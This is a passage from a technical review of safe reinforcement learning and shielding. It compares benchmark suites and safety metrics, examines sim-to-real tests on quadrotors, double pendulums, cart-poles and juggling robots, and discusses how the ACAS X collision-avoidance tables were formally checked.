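| Suite | Randomness | Equations or model supplied | Jumps or contact | State variables | Hidden state | How it scores safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | starting direction, goal positions | no, simulator only | contact with obstacles, boxes and vases | many, depending on the robot | yes, in tasks with camera images only | expected cost |
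| safe-control-gym | start, masses and lengths, noise, outside forces | yes, as formulas | none in the equations | 2, 4 or 6 | if the user disturbs measurements or varies masses | violations of set limits at each step |
| realworldrl-suite | start, physical parameters, disturbances | no | yes, in walking tasks | 4 for the cart-pole, more for a humanoid | if the user disturbs measurements | violations of limits on the state |
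| MASA-Safe-RL, cart-poles | start only | in the documentation, not in the program's interface | none | 4 | none | expected cost, probability, or rules about whole runs |
| MASA-Safe-RL, grids and mazes | random transitions | transition probabilities for most | moves between cells | up to 262,088 numbered states | none | as for the cart-poles |
| MiniGridSafe | slippery tiles, repeated actions, other agents | yes, generated automatically | moves between cells | positions on a small grid | none for the shield | probability, or worst case if there are other agents |

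No suite in the table combines exact equations, impacts and random noise, the features that make the bouncing ball useful. safe-control-gym has equations and noise but no impacts, while Safety-Gymnasium includes impacts but lacks the equations needed to compute a shield.

MASA-Safe-RL has a similar gap inside a single library. MASA-Safe-RL's *Single Agent* page lists 16 environments, and 11 of them give the user a model, either as a full table of transition probabilities or as a list of possible next states. All 11 are grids, mazes or a data buffer. The only moving physical systems are the two cart-poles, and a program can only run them step by step. (The larger Pacman maze has 262,088 states and five actions, so a full table would need about 340 billion entries. That is presumably why the library lists only the possible next states.)

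Systems like the ball fit better in ARCH, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools. Its category for stochastic models has no row in the table because its problems change from year to year. According to *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), the organisers run the tools centrally to compare them fairly, although the tools differ even in the types of randomness they accept. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a water distribution network as a new problem and adds simplified problems so that tools that previously had no task in common can compete on the same one. ARCH compares tools that prove properties or compute policies from a model, so its results are little help in judging how well a learner performs.

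### What counts as safe

Safety-Gymnasium returns a cost alongside the reward at every step. By the definition of Ji and colleagues, a policy is acceptable if its expected discounted cost stays within a budget $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Bigr] \le b$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision after 500 steps counts for 0.7% as much as one at the start, although it does as much damage. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this when training RECREG's backup policy by giving every run with a violation the same cost, however late the violation occurs.

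The choice of score can also change how safe a controller looks. On a navigation task from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, RECREG cut the violation rate from 5.6% to 0.5%. If this rate is the share of steps that are unsafe, a 1,000-step run would still contain five unsafe steps on average. A user who needs the whole run to be safe would learn little from this rate.

In the cart-pole task on MASA-Safe-RL's *Cartpole* page, leaving the stable region incurs a single cost of 1 and ends the run, so the average cost per run equals the probability of a violation. A method that limits only average cost can therefore do as well there as one designed to limit that probability. The two methods could behave very differently in a task where the robot can enter a hazard, leave it and return.

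A required safety probability is a clearer standard, though checking it takes many runs. Goodall and Belardinelli write that RECREG matched its limits in almost all cases. In their detailed results, however, each of its two learning modes averaged below the required probability in four of nine tasks. Most of these gaps are about two percentage points or less, and some are within the reported error. On a small Pacman maze, the mode that learns without a model reached 89% instead of the required 99%.

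Benchmark scores can leave out training altogether. *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, which merges environments from several earlier papers, compares five learning algorithms by a cost criterion. Its software could also measure safety during training, but the paper leaves that question out of scope. A comparison of finished policies does not count the accidents a pre-shield prevents during training, and preventing those accidents was most of what the shield contributed on the water tank.

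### How preparation can remove the difficulty

Waga and colleagues wanted a shield for systems without a known model, so their program learns a model during training. The learned model gives exactly one output for each sequence of inputs, which are the controller's actions and any disturbances the program can observe. If something unobserved, such as a patch of ice, changed the outcome, the same sequence would appear in the data with two different results, and no model of this kind could fit both.

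To meet this requirement, they changed their seven test tasks by removing all randomness that the shield could not observe and replacing continuous actions with short lists of choices. The water tank kept its random flows because the simulator reports the exact inflow and outflow to the shield every second. Using the method on a real tank would require accurate flow meters on both pipes.

The car-racing game changed the most. The standard game generates a new course for each run, while the benchmark version always uses the same one, with smoother bends. The driver can give only one of five commands at a time (accelerate, brake, left, right or nothing), so the car cannot brake and steer at once. The shield receives a summary of the picture with nine possible values, based on whether the car is on the road, on the grass or outside the arena, and whether the road ahead bends left, bends right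 or runs straight.

On this course, the car spun out in 180 training runs without the shield and roughly 41 with it, a drop of about 77%. Training and testing used the same course, so the result is weak evidence of how the shield would perform on unfamiliar roads.

The shield performed much worse on a grid where a second robot moves at random. Training runs with a collision fell by only a fifth, from 6,996 to 5,623, and the finished controllers were safe in 73% of test runs, compared with 80% without a shield. Waga and colleagues suspect that the shield sometimes blocked useful exploration because it treated harmless situations like dangerous ones. The racing and grid tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to the second robot's randomness alone, but the racing result by itself gives too favourable a picture of the method.

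Waga and colleagues describe the changes and name probabilistic systems as future work. The comparison with an unshielded learner on the same tasks is still fair, but the changes limit the range of systems to which the results apply.

A probabilistic shield normally requires someone to write a model of the environment in a special language, and few reinforcement learning researchers know one. In MiniGridSafe, Pranger and Könighofer generate the model directly from the program that defines the grid, and they describe the model and program as "aligned by construction". This saves a lot of work and prevents transcription errors, but it also means an unmodified test can't show what happens when the model is wrong.

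Suppose an agent falls into lava only if it slips twice in a row. If the shield is set to a slip probability of 10%, the calculated risk is 1%, and a shield with a 1% threshold allows the route. If the real slip probability is 20%, the risk is 4%, four times the threshold. This mismatch can't arise by accident in MiniGridSafe, because the shield always receives the probability that the simulator uses.

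The published test used a grid with lava and a 10% chance of slipping north or south. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with shields set to thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, with five runs per setting. Both shields kept the number of falls small, and the agents earned high rewards early in training. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava until the end of training. This is good evidence that the software works and that a decent reward doesn't imply safety, but it doesn't show how shields perform when their model of the environment is wrong.

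Their second test does include a deliberate mismatch, which makes the shield more cautious than necessary. An opponent patrols the grid along a fixed route, but the shield is designed for one that always makes the most dangerous move. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably. The shield should also work against a much cleverer opponent, but the test did not include one.

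### What surveys say about the range of tests

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sorts environments by the number of agents, the form of the cost signal, typical tasks and intended applications. These categories help a researcher find a driving or robotics task, but they don't show whether the noise has known bounds, whether the equations are available, or how many papers have used each environment. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* compares verification tools on almost opposite criteria, including the type of randomness, its distribution and the class of model. A method could therefore look widely tested in one field without having been tested on any of the difficulties that the other field uses to classify its problems.

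In an earlier review of safe robot control, Yuan and colleagues found a related split between control and reinforcement learning researchers, who relied on prior models to very different degrees. They also found few open-source simulations and controllers, and they built safe-control-gym to address these problems. Pranger and Könighofer describe a similar problem with shielding. Its theory is well developed, but reinforcement learning researchers have rarely applied it because the tools did not fit their usual software.

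Even a careful comparison can include a task that is too easy to show which safety method is better. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared ways of correcting unsafe actions on a pendulum and a quadrotor. In one group of its results, every listed method scored between −0.07 and −0.09, and the baseline was among the best. A task like that can still be used to confirm that a safety method does no harm.

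Ji and colleagues ran 16 algorithms in 54 environments, the largest comparison by number of tasks. Many environments in such a suite combine the same robots, goals and obstacles. The tasks are scored by expected cost, which does not measure how often a run contains any violation.

### Small shared tests, for and against

The best argument for small benchmarks is that the right answer can be worked out. A model checker can calculate the safety rate directly from the transition probabilities, whereas estimating a rate of 99% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500 simulated runs.

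Small systems also make faults easier to trace. When the ball stopped bouncing under a sampled shield, Brorholt and colleagues added sample points and the failure disappeared, which suggested that the shield had missed some transitions. With a simulated humanoid, a failure could come from the shield, the learned model, the contact physics or bad luck in training, and nobody knows the true safe set.

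Small systems can still be hard to control. Yuan and colleagues follow the advice that a benchmark should be hard enough to expose problems in a controller's design and simple enough for people to understand the comparison. All three of their systems are unstable. In the cart-pole, the cart must also move left before it can travel right, because otherwise the pole falls backwards.

Sharing the code also matters, since results in reinforcement learning can depend on random seeds and minor settings. But a shared suite can change. Ji and colleagues had to replace the software beneath Safety Gym, which lost support after 2021, and they adjusted two of its robots to stop them from oscillating. These changes were sensible, but they mean that scores from the old and new suites are not strictly comparable.

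One argument against small benchmarks is that researchers can tune a method until it passes. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that a user who doesn't know the right look-ahead for RECREG can increase it until the method reaches the desired safety probability. This takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a real machine each look-ahead that was too short would cause actual safety violations. But tuning doesn't always favour the new method. Waga and colleagues adjusted their learning settings where the defaults worked badly for the unshielded learner, which if anything helped the baseline.

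The environments' low dimension is a harder problem. With ten intervals per variable, the quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane needs a million grid cells, while one that flies freely needs a trillion. Even if computing time grew only in proportion to the number of cells, a shield that takes a minute to compute for the first would take about two years for the second. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that their tool can handle only small state spaces because it stores every state explicitly.

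On balance, small benchmarks are worth keeping as a first test because failure on them is informative. If a shield violates its own guarantee on a 20-state data buffer, it has a bug or a false assumption that a researcher can probably find in an afternoon. Passing is much less informative, especially if the shield and the simulator share a model. Larger suites add physical contact and camera images, but they don't fill this gap by themselves because they usually omit the equations a designer would need for a proof.

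The shared model is the easiest weakness to fix. In safe-control-gym, a researcher can already give the controller and the simulator different values for the mass. A MiniGridSafe user could generate the shield with a slip probability of 10% and then test it at 20%. Repeating the test at several probabilities would show how quickly the safety rate falls as the model becomes less accurate. This would be more useful to an engineer than another perfect score with the correct model.

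## Experiments on laboratory hardware

In simulation, researchers can test how a shield handles model error by setting a slip probability different from the one the shield assumes, so they know the size of the error. On a physical machine, the error comes from friction, late radio messages and air currents, and its size is unknown beforehand. The most useful experiments therefore run the same controller in simulation and on the machine. Few experiments do this, and most of those use controllers without a shield.

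### Flying through gates

A competition at the robotics conference IROS in 2022 produced the closest match between simulation and hardware. Teams wrote controllers in the simulator safe-control-gym, and the organisers then ran them unchanged on a Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition*). The quadrotor had to fly through gates in a fixed order, avoid obstacles and stop at a target. The controller received a gate's exact position only when the quadrotor was within half a metre of it. A flight counted as safe if the quadrotor hit nothing and stayed within the limits on its position and commands.

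The organisers first checked the simulator by flying seven test controllers 30 times each. The real paths differed from the simulated ones by less than 5 cm on average. They then ran the controllers of the three best teams ten times in simulation and ten times in real flight. The simulated times below come from the teams' own tests, on courses of varying difficulty.

| Team | Simulated flight time | Real flight time |
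|---|---|---|
| H² | 11.1 s | about 11 s |
| USTC | 9.7 to 12.5 s | 15.9 s |
| Ekuflie | 10 to 11.5 s | about 21 s |

Ekuflie's controller solved a demanding optimization problem before each command. The simulator set no time limit, but a real quadrotor keeps moving while the controller computes, and this one needed 30 commands per second. Teetaert and colleagues think computing time and radio delay most likely slowed the control loop, but the team wanted to investigate further. When the optimization failed to keep up, the controller switched to a slow mode the team had added to keep the quadrotor in the air. A shield similarly switches to its backup controller when a check takes too long.

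Ekuflie's position errors between simulation and reality are hard to reconcile with the flight times. They were the smallest of the three teams', at about 0.2 m in each horizontal direction. If the simulated quadrotor had finished in half the time, it would have been much further from the real one for most of the flight. The simulated flights in that comparison were therefore probably slow as well.

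USTC's real quadrotor fell a few seconds behind its simulated counterpart. The winner, H², used no learning. Its controller slowed the planned flight whenever the quadrotor strayed from the planned path, which may have helped the system cope with real-world delays.

Teetaert and colleagues judge that the controllers transferred well, especially on safety, but they give no collision count for the 30 real flights. In Ekuflie's simulations of the hardest course, 2 of 100 runs ended in a collision. At that rate, there is an 82% chance that ten real flights would all avoid a collision.

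The flights also avoided most of the state estimation problem, because a camera system in the laboratory measured the quadrotor's position. Ekuflie still had to estimate the speed from successive positions. At 30 readings per second, errors of 1 mm in opposite directions in two successive readings change the estimate by 6 cm/s. A quadrotor that relied on its own sensors outdoors would face much larger errors.

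### Safety filters that switch back and forth

Even when each correction is reasonable, a safety filter can make a real quadrotor oscillate, which engineers call chattering. For example, the controller steers towards a position limit, the filter pushes the quadrotor back, and the cycle repeats.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, studied it on a simulated cart-pole and a real Crazyflie. Their filter looks for a sequence of commands that keeps the system safe for all model errors within a known bound. Among the safe sequences, it picks the one that minimizes

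$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} 0.85^j\,\|\pi(x_j)-u_j\|^2$$

where $\pi(x_j)$ is the command the controller would choose $j$ steps ahead and $u_j$ is the filter's command. With $M=1$, the filter changes the next command as little as possible and ignores the corrections it will need later. A larger $M$ makes it intervene earlier and more gently.

On the real quadrotor, the controller's reference path extended 1.5 m to either side of the centre, while the filter had to keep the quadrotor within 0.75 m of the centre and below 0.5 m/s. The researchers flew five trials with each version of the filter. Near the limit, the quadrotor swung back and forth over 16.3 cm with $M=1$ and over 3.6 cm with the longer lookahead of $M=10$. The $M=10$ filter intervened in 194 of 497 steps on average, compared with 76 for $M=1$, so fewer interventions do not mean smoother flight.

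The simulated cart-pole, which had to keep its pole within 9.2 degrees, also chattered. Its model was almost exact, with a largest error of 0.0014 per step, so chattering can occur even with an accurate model. The largest error for the real quadrotor's model was 0.0449 per step, but the two systems have different variables, so comparing these errors doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality.

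Chattering can make a small model error larger. Engineers usually measure a quadrotor's response with smooth test commands. If the filter chatters, reversing its commands several times a second, the motors and inner control loops may respond in ways that the tests never covered. The model error may then exceed the bound that the safety proof depends on.

*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) traces chattering to another cause. A filter based on a control barrier function can correct a command only if the command affects the function's safety condition. In some states it doesn't, so the filter stops working there. In both simulation and flight, a filter with one such function chattered and let the system leave the safe set, while a filter with several functions prevented both problems. The simulation correctly predicted the hardware failure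 because the fault lay in the filter's design.

### How a guarantee changes on the way to hardware

In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig used a similar filter during and after reinforcement learning. They tested the finished policies in simulation from 100 starting states and found no violations with the filter on. They then flew a real Crazyflie around a figure of eight, five times per setting. The real task used a different path and a simpler model, so the simulated and real scores can't be compared directly.

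Training with the filter raised the score from 80 to 86% of the maximum in simulation, and from 70 to 84% on the hardware. The researchers suggest that the filter was more cautious on the hardware than in simulation, so a policy trained without it was less prepared for its interventions. They do not report the number of violations in the real flights.

The experiment is more informative about the filter's assumed bound on model error. The largest error per step was 0.0205 in simulation but 0.1267 on the real quadrotor, where there were many outliers. The researchers set the bound to 0.0515, the mean error plus three standard deviations, rather than to this maximum, so some of the errors they had already measured were larger than the filter assumed possible. Even if the errors had followed a normal distribution, about one step in 740 would have exceeded the bound, or about one step per two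 15 s flights.

The researchers also softened the safety limits. When their filter found no command that satisfied all of them, it could exceed a limit and incur a penalty, and this was necessary in the real flights. It was a sensible way to keep a quadrotor in the air, but the worst-case guarantee no longer applied as stated because the limits were no longer hard.

A simple model can fail on hardware even in one dimension. *Optimized Control Invariance Conditions for Uncertain Input-Constrained Nonlinear Control Systems* (2023) reports an experiment in which a Crazyflie quadrotor hovered at 1.4 m and then received a constant downward command equal to 3% of its weight. A filter that treated the quadrotor as a point mass failed to keep it in the safe set, but one that added a correction learned by five neural networks from flight data succeeded.

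Motor limits leave even less room for error. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) simulated quadrotor flights, some of which cleared obstacles by 1 mm or less. At 1 m/s, a quadrotor whose controller acts 25 times a second moves 4 cm between decisions. The study also found that tight acceleration limits can leave no command that satisfies the filter's safety conditions.

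### Double pendulums in simulation and in the laboratory

A double pendulum consists of two links, with a shoulder joint at the top and an elbow between them. A motor drives only one joint, the shoulder in the pendubot and the elbow in the acrobot. The controller has to swing the links up from rest and balance them upright. Small differences in the motion can grow quickly, so an imperfect simulator's predictions soon diverge from the real pendulum's motion.

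RealAIGym, an open project that compares controllers on simple machines, has used this task in a series of competitions. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato et al., 2025) reports the results of the 2024 event. The four best entries from the simulation stage, all based on reinforcement learning, advanced to tests on a real double pendulum. Each controller had ten 10-second trials per machine, while random torques disturbed both joints.

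The simulated performance score is zero if the swing-up fails and otherwise rewards speed, low energy use and smooth commands. The robustness score is the share of simulated swing-ups that succeed under wrong model parameters, noise, slow motors, delays and random pushes.

| Machine | Method | Simulated performance | Simulated robustness | Successes in 10 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | HistorySAC | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1 |
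| Acrobot | AR-EAPO | 0.63 | 0.73 | 8 |
| Acrobot | EvolSAC | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Acrobot | MC-PILCO | 0.31 | 0.24 | 10 |
| Pendubot | HistorySAC | 0.68 | 0.77 | 7 |
| Pendubot | AR-EAPO | 0.66 | 0.91 | 10 |
| Pendubot | EvolSAC | 0.60 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Pendubot | MC-PILCO | 0.48 | 0.61 | 10 |

On both machines, MC-PILCO had the lowest scores in simulation but succeeded in every real trial. It learns a model from recorded motion, and for the hardware stage its team trained it on data from the real pendulum. Wiebe and colleagues attribute its success on the acrobot to this training, because the data captured effects that the simple equations leave out.

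Teams could retrain or adjust their entries between the stages, so the table compares methods more than fixed controllers. EvolSAC probably came closest to a direct transfer, because its team could not attend and did not tune it for the machine at the event. *AI Olympics challenge with Evolutionary Soft Actor Critic* (2024) reports that EvolSAC succeeded on both machines in simulated trials, which also lasted 10 s. It succeeded in only two of 20 real trials.

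HistorySAC's team tried to correct the simulator by adjusting its physical parameters until the simulated motion matched recordings of the real hardware. They used only the first 1.5 s of each recording because errors build up and make longer recordings hard to fit. The correction was enough for seven successes on the pendubot but only one on the acrobot.

A trial counted as a success if the tip of the pendulum was high enough at the end, even if the pendulum had fallen and swung up again. The results therefore don't measure safety in the sense of a shield. They do show that a robustness test covering many disturbances can rank controllers in the wrong order for a particular machine.

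Later competitions made the task harder and relied less on simulation. The third required a controller that works from any starting position, and *Real-Time Model Predictive Control for the Swing-Up Problem* (Burchard and Stark, 2025) describes one entry. In the fourth, teams develop their controllers directly on pendulums they operate over the internet, without knowing the masses or friction in advance.

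In *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis (2026) report ten runs per setting for the controller they entered in the fourth competition. The controller repeatedly computes the best motion from a model and uses no reinforcement learning. It succeeded in every pendubot run, with or without a sudden torque from the motor. On the acrobot, it succeeded in all ten undisturbed runs and seven of the ten disturbed ones. They give no simulated success rates for comparison.

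Their measurements help explain why friction matters so much for the acrobot, whose shoulder has no motor to overcome it. They measured the shoulder friction at about 0.003 newton metres. With their values for mass and length, gravity exerts the same torque on a straight pendulum leaning 1.5 degrees. At smaller angles, friction alone can hold the shoulder still until the controller pushes hard enough, and then the shoulder moves abruptly. To get reliable results, Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis had to apply up to 0.005 newton metres at the shoulder, although that joint nominally has no motor in this task.

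### The cart-pole that broke its wheel

In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained two policies for a physical cart-pole, one to balance the pole and one to swing it up. Both used a detailed model of the laboratory's equipment.

The balancing policy worked on the hardware without further training. Training in simulation continued until the policy could balance the pole for 20 s in at least 95% of 5,000 runs. On the real cart, Xu and Tran recorded five runs in which they tapped the pole by hand, and the policy recovered from leans of up to about 14 degrees each time.

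The first swing-up policy also worked in simulation, but on the real cart it broke a plastic wheel within about 2 s. It had switched the motor from −10 to 10 volts in under 0.05 s, and the wheel broke when the cart slipped while changing direction. In the simulator, such switching is often the fastest way to add energy and does no damage, because the equations don't model the wheel slipping or breaking.

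A shield that enforced the usual cart-pole limits would probably not have prevented the damage to the wheel. Every voltage was within the manufacturer's range, and neither the pole's angle nor the cart's position shows how fast the voltage is changing. The designer would have had to add the previous voltage to the state and limit the change per step, a restriction much like the water tank's valve rule. A chattering filter could even cause this kind of damage by repeatedly reversing a controller's commands.

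Xu and Tran instead smoothed the policy's commands with a low-pass filter and varied the model's parameters during training. In all of their experiments, the new policy swung the pole high enough for the balancing policy to take over. However, smoothing also delays braking. If the filter has a time constant of 0.05 s, the voltage completes only 63% of a requested change in that time. A shield that assumes instant braking would then intervene too late, so its model has to include the filter.

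Xu and Tran did not use a shield, and the evidence still doesn't include a matched test of a cart-pole with the same shield in simulation and on a real track.

### How much a real ball's bounce varies

Juggling machines are the closest physical counterpart to the bouncing ball. The best known is probably Reist and D'Andrea's blind juggler, which keeps a ball bouncing without cameras. Nobody seems to have compared such a machine's rebounds with the toy model's range of 85 to 97%, or tested a shield made for the toy ball on one of these machines.

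Such a machine could test the toy model's predictions. If a ball is dropped from 4 m many times, its next peak should average 3.32 m, with a standard deviation of 0.25 m, and always lie between 2.89 and 3.76 m. Every height in that range should occur, and each bounce should be independent of the last.

Real rebounds depend on more than chance. *Analytic Model of Variable Characteristic of Coefficient of Restitution* (2014) treats the share of speed that a soccer ball keeps after a bounce as a variable, and its experiments record the ball's air pressure and collision speed. If that share depends on speed, a ball falling from a low height will bounce differently from one falling from higher up, and if it depends on pressure, a slow leak will weaken every bounce.

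A machine that hits the ball adds its own energy losses. *A Tunably Compliant Origami Mechanism for Dynamically Dexterous Robots* (2019) describes a folded, springy paddle that bounces a ball vertically. The model treats the paddle as a damped spring, so a hit takes time, whereas hits in the toy game are instantaneous. The paddle also absorbs energy, and its motors must compress it before each hit to make up for the loss. The researchers measured the mean and spread of the peak heights over 100 bounces per experiment. Peak height depends on both the paddle and the ball, so even very regular peaks would not show how much the ball's own rebound varies.

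Other builders try to remove the variation. The robot arm in *High Acceleration Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Juggling with Binary Rewards* (2020) catches hard balls partly filled with sand, which absorbs their energy and stops them bouncing out. Its funnel-shaped hand then slides each ball to the centre. This makes the task repeatable enough to learn on a real robot, but it also removes the rebound that makes the toy ball difficult.

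*Rapid On-Robot Learning for Dynamic Manipulation Skills* (2026) gives an example of variation that lasts. After the researchers cleaned the juggling balls and the robot's palm and fingers, the learned behaviour no longer worked reliably, and the robot had to practise again to adapt. The toy model does not include lasting changes like this, because it draws a new value at every bounce.

In the toy model, six consecutive bounces that each keep at most 87% of the ball's speed occur about once in 47,000 sequences. A slightly soft ball might bounce like that every time, so a shield built from samples could pass many random runs and still fail with that ball.

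### What a few dozen trials can show

Even a few hardware trials can usually reveal common failures. If a controller fails half the time, five trials have a 97% chance of including at least one failure. In the acrobot trials, MC-PILCO succeeded ten times out of ten and was clearly more reliable than HistorySAC, which succeeded once. AR-EAPO succeeded eight times, which is too close to MC-PILCO's result to show a difference in reliability. If two equally reliable controllers run ten trials each and fail twice in total, there is a 47% chance that both failures come from the same controller.

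Experiments on hardware can't run enough trials to rule out rare failures. By the same calculation as for the simulated ball, after ten trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 37% at 99% confidence, and after 30 it could be as high as 14%. A controller that fails once in 100 trials would complete 30 without a failure about three-quarters of the time. A million one-minute trials, the number run for the simulated ball, would take almost two years of continuous testing.

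Even these limits are valid only if the trials are independent and resemble later use. Ten flights in one room with the same quadrotor share its battery, its motors and any error in its camera system. They provide little evidence of how another quadrotor would fly, or how this one will fly after a year of wear.

The same flights can provide far more evidence about the shield's assumptions than about crashes. Five 15 s flights at 25 decisions per second give 1,875 steps at which a researcher can compare the predicted state with the measured one. If no error exceeds the assumed bound and the steps are independent, the 99% upper confidence limit on the rate of larger errors is still one every 16 s. But a single error above the bound would show that the worst-case proof doesn't apply to that machine, even if every flight lands safely.

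## Controllers in use that were designed on simple models

Some controllers in use were designed on models not much larger than the bouncing ball's. The clearest case is ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its core is a table of scores computed from a small Markov decision process. Several shielding benchmarks are also labelled "industrial", but their results come from simulated models.

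### Two aircraft as a Markov decision process

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, is meant to replace TCAS, which large passenger aircraft must carry today. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, advise the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. TCAS uses hand-written rules that project both aircraft along straight lines. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that even small changes to these rules can have effects that are hard to predict, and that TCAS gives many unnecessary alerts in dense traffic.

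ACAS X replaces the rules with an MDP. For vertical advisories, its state has five variables: the difference in height between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time $\tau$ until they are horizontally close. The other aircraft, called the intruder, has normally distributed random accelerations with mean zero. The pilot has the same chance of responding at each step. If that chance were 20% per second, the average delay would be 5 s, but 11% of pilots would still not have reacted after 10 s.

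ACAS X assigns a large penalty to a collision and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Like the penalty for a dead ball, the collision penalty is weighed against other penalties, so ACAS X is not a worst-case shield.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the result with a simplified version that can only advise climbing, descending or nothing. When a collision is too close for either maneuver to prevent, the best policy gives no advisory, since an alert would only add a penalty. The policy also waits when both aircraft are flying level at almost the same height and there is still time, because it may soon become clear which one will end up higher.

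A program computes the scores backward from $\tau = 0$, where it is known whether the aircraft have collided. If $x$ stands for the other four variables, the score of advisory $a$ is

$$Q_\tau(x,a) = R(x,a) + \sum_{x'} T(x' \mid x,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_{\tau-1}(x',a')$$

where $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state and $R$ is the immediate reward, which is negative for a costly advisory. Each time step needs only the scores from the step after it. In flight, the system has a list of possible states $x_i$ with probabilities $b_i$, because its sensors are imperfect. It chooses the advisory with the highest average score $\sum_i b_i\,Q_\tau(x_i,a)$, after corrections for things the MDP leaves out, such as the danger of descending near the ground.

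Reducing the horizontal motion to a single time keeps the table small. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) gives the sizes for a development version called run 13. A grid that included the horizontal distance, speed and angle would have 649 billion points. Run 13 instead used one table with 698,819 points to estimate the time and another with 38 million to score the advisories, about 17,000 times fewer points in total.

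### Tests on a separate model and in flight

Engineers tested ACAS X on encounter models built from recorded air traffic. One set of models used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. In each model, one statistical network generates the starting situation and another generates the motion of both aircraft from step to step. The test traffic can therefore move in ways that the design model's simple random accelerations don't capture. In MiniGridSafe, by contrast, the test environment normally uses the same probabilities that the shield was designed with.

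The main safety metric is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other (about 150 and 30 m). If this happened in one encounter per billion, engineers would have to simulate billions of encounters to estimate the rate. They can instead generate dangerous encounters more often and give them less weight in the result, so that an encounter generated 1,000 times too often counts as a thousandth of one. Another method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failures.

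Tuning ACAS X took 15 months of alternating between simulated tests and changes to the logic. A system tuned this way may work better in its test model than in real traffic, so flight tests and evaluations by outside groups matter.

The developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. The aircraft kept a safe distance throughout, so the flights could not measure how often the system prevents a collision. Even 279 encounters without a failure would have shown only, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate was at most 1.6%. The flights were more useful for checking the simulator, and they revealed several performance problems. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations across the United States then led to changes in the early traffic warnings and the tracking software.

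As of October 2025, ACAS Xa had a published international standard, and the FAA had issued an order telling manufacturers how to build it. TCAS was still the mandated system, and Katz and colleagues expect the two to share the airspace for a long time. They call ACAS X operational but don't say how many aircraft carry it or give a safety record in airline service.

### Checking the advisories against worst-case responses

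The scores in the table minimize an average penalty, so they don't show whether a particular advisory is safe. Jeannin and colleagues checked the advisories' safety with a model that has no probabilities. For the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the model assumes the pilot accelerates upward at no less than a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that speed. Every permitted response then keeps the aircraft on or above the path of the slowest one, so an intruder that stays far enough below that path is safe from a near collision, however the pilot complies. The researchers used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to prove that such conditions ensure safety in the model. They then compared the conditions with the table's advice at all 649 billion combinations of grid values.

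The check covered the worst case only for the responding pilot, including extreme responses that the MDP treats as unlikely. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, although its random motion is a central part of the MDP. The pilot's delay was at most 3 s, whereas the MDP allows longer ones.

With a 3 s delay, 97.7% of the points either were safe or had no safe advisory available. At the other 2.3% (about 15 billion points), the recommended advisory could lead to a near collision even though another advisory would have been safe.

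In one of these cases, an aircraft climbs at 50 feet per second while an intruder 1,200 feet above it descends at the same speed. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they meet after about 22 s. Without an advisory, each would move 1,111 feet vertically, and they would pass with about 1,020 feet between them. The table's advice was not to climb. A pilot who levelled off at a quarter of gravity would gain only another 155 feet, leaving a vertical separation of

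$$|1200 - 1111 - 155| = 66 \text{ feet}$$

This counts as a near collision, and the advisory would have caused it. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault largely to a poor estimate of the horizontal timing, which came from the simplification that made the table small enough to compute.

The check gives every grid point the same weight, so the 2.3% is not the probability of bad advice in flight. In one reported case, an aircraft climbs at 10,000 feet per minute, twice the top of the typical range. The first check also assumed that the pilot follows a single advisory indefinitely, although ACAS X can issue a new one every second. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, allowed one later correction. The number of problem points fell to between 32 and 899 million, at most 0.14% of the grid, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.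 Some of these may be harmless, because the conditions are stricter than safety requires.

But the check could also miss problems, because it assumed perfect measurements and covered only the grid points. Between grid points, ACAS X interpolates the scores, so it can choose an advisory that is not the best at any neighboring point.

The developers began improving the timing estimate in response to the first study. Jeannin and colleagues proposed using the problem cases as simulation tests and building the safety conditions into ACAS X. Three ways of building them in were still under discussion in 2015: penalizing unsafe advisories when computing the table, penalizing them in flight, and checking the final advisory and replacing it if necessary. The third would amount to a post-shield. Both studies examined run 13, so they don't show how many problem points remained in later versions.

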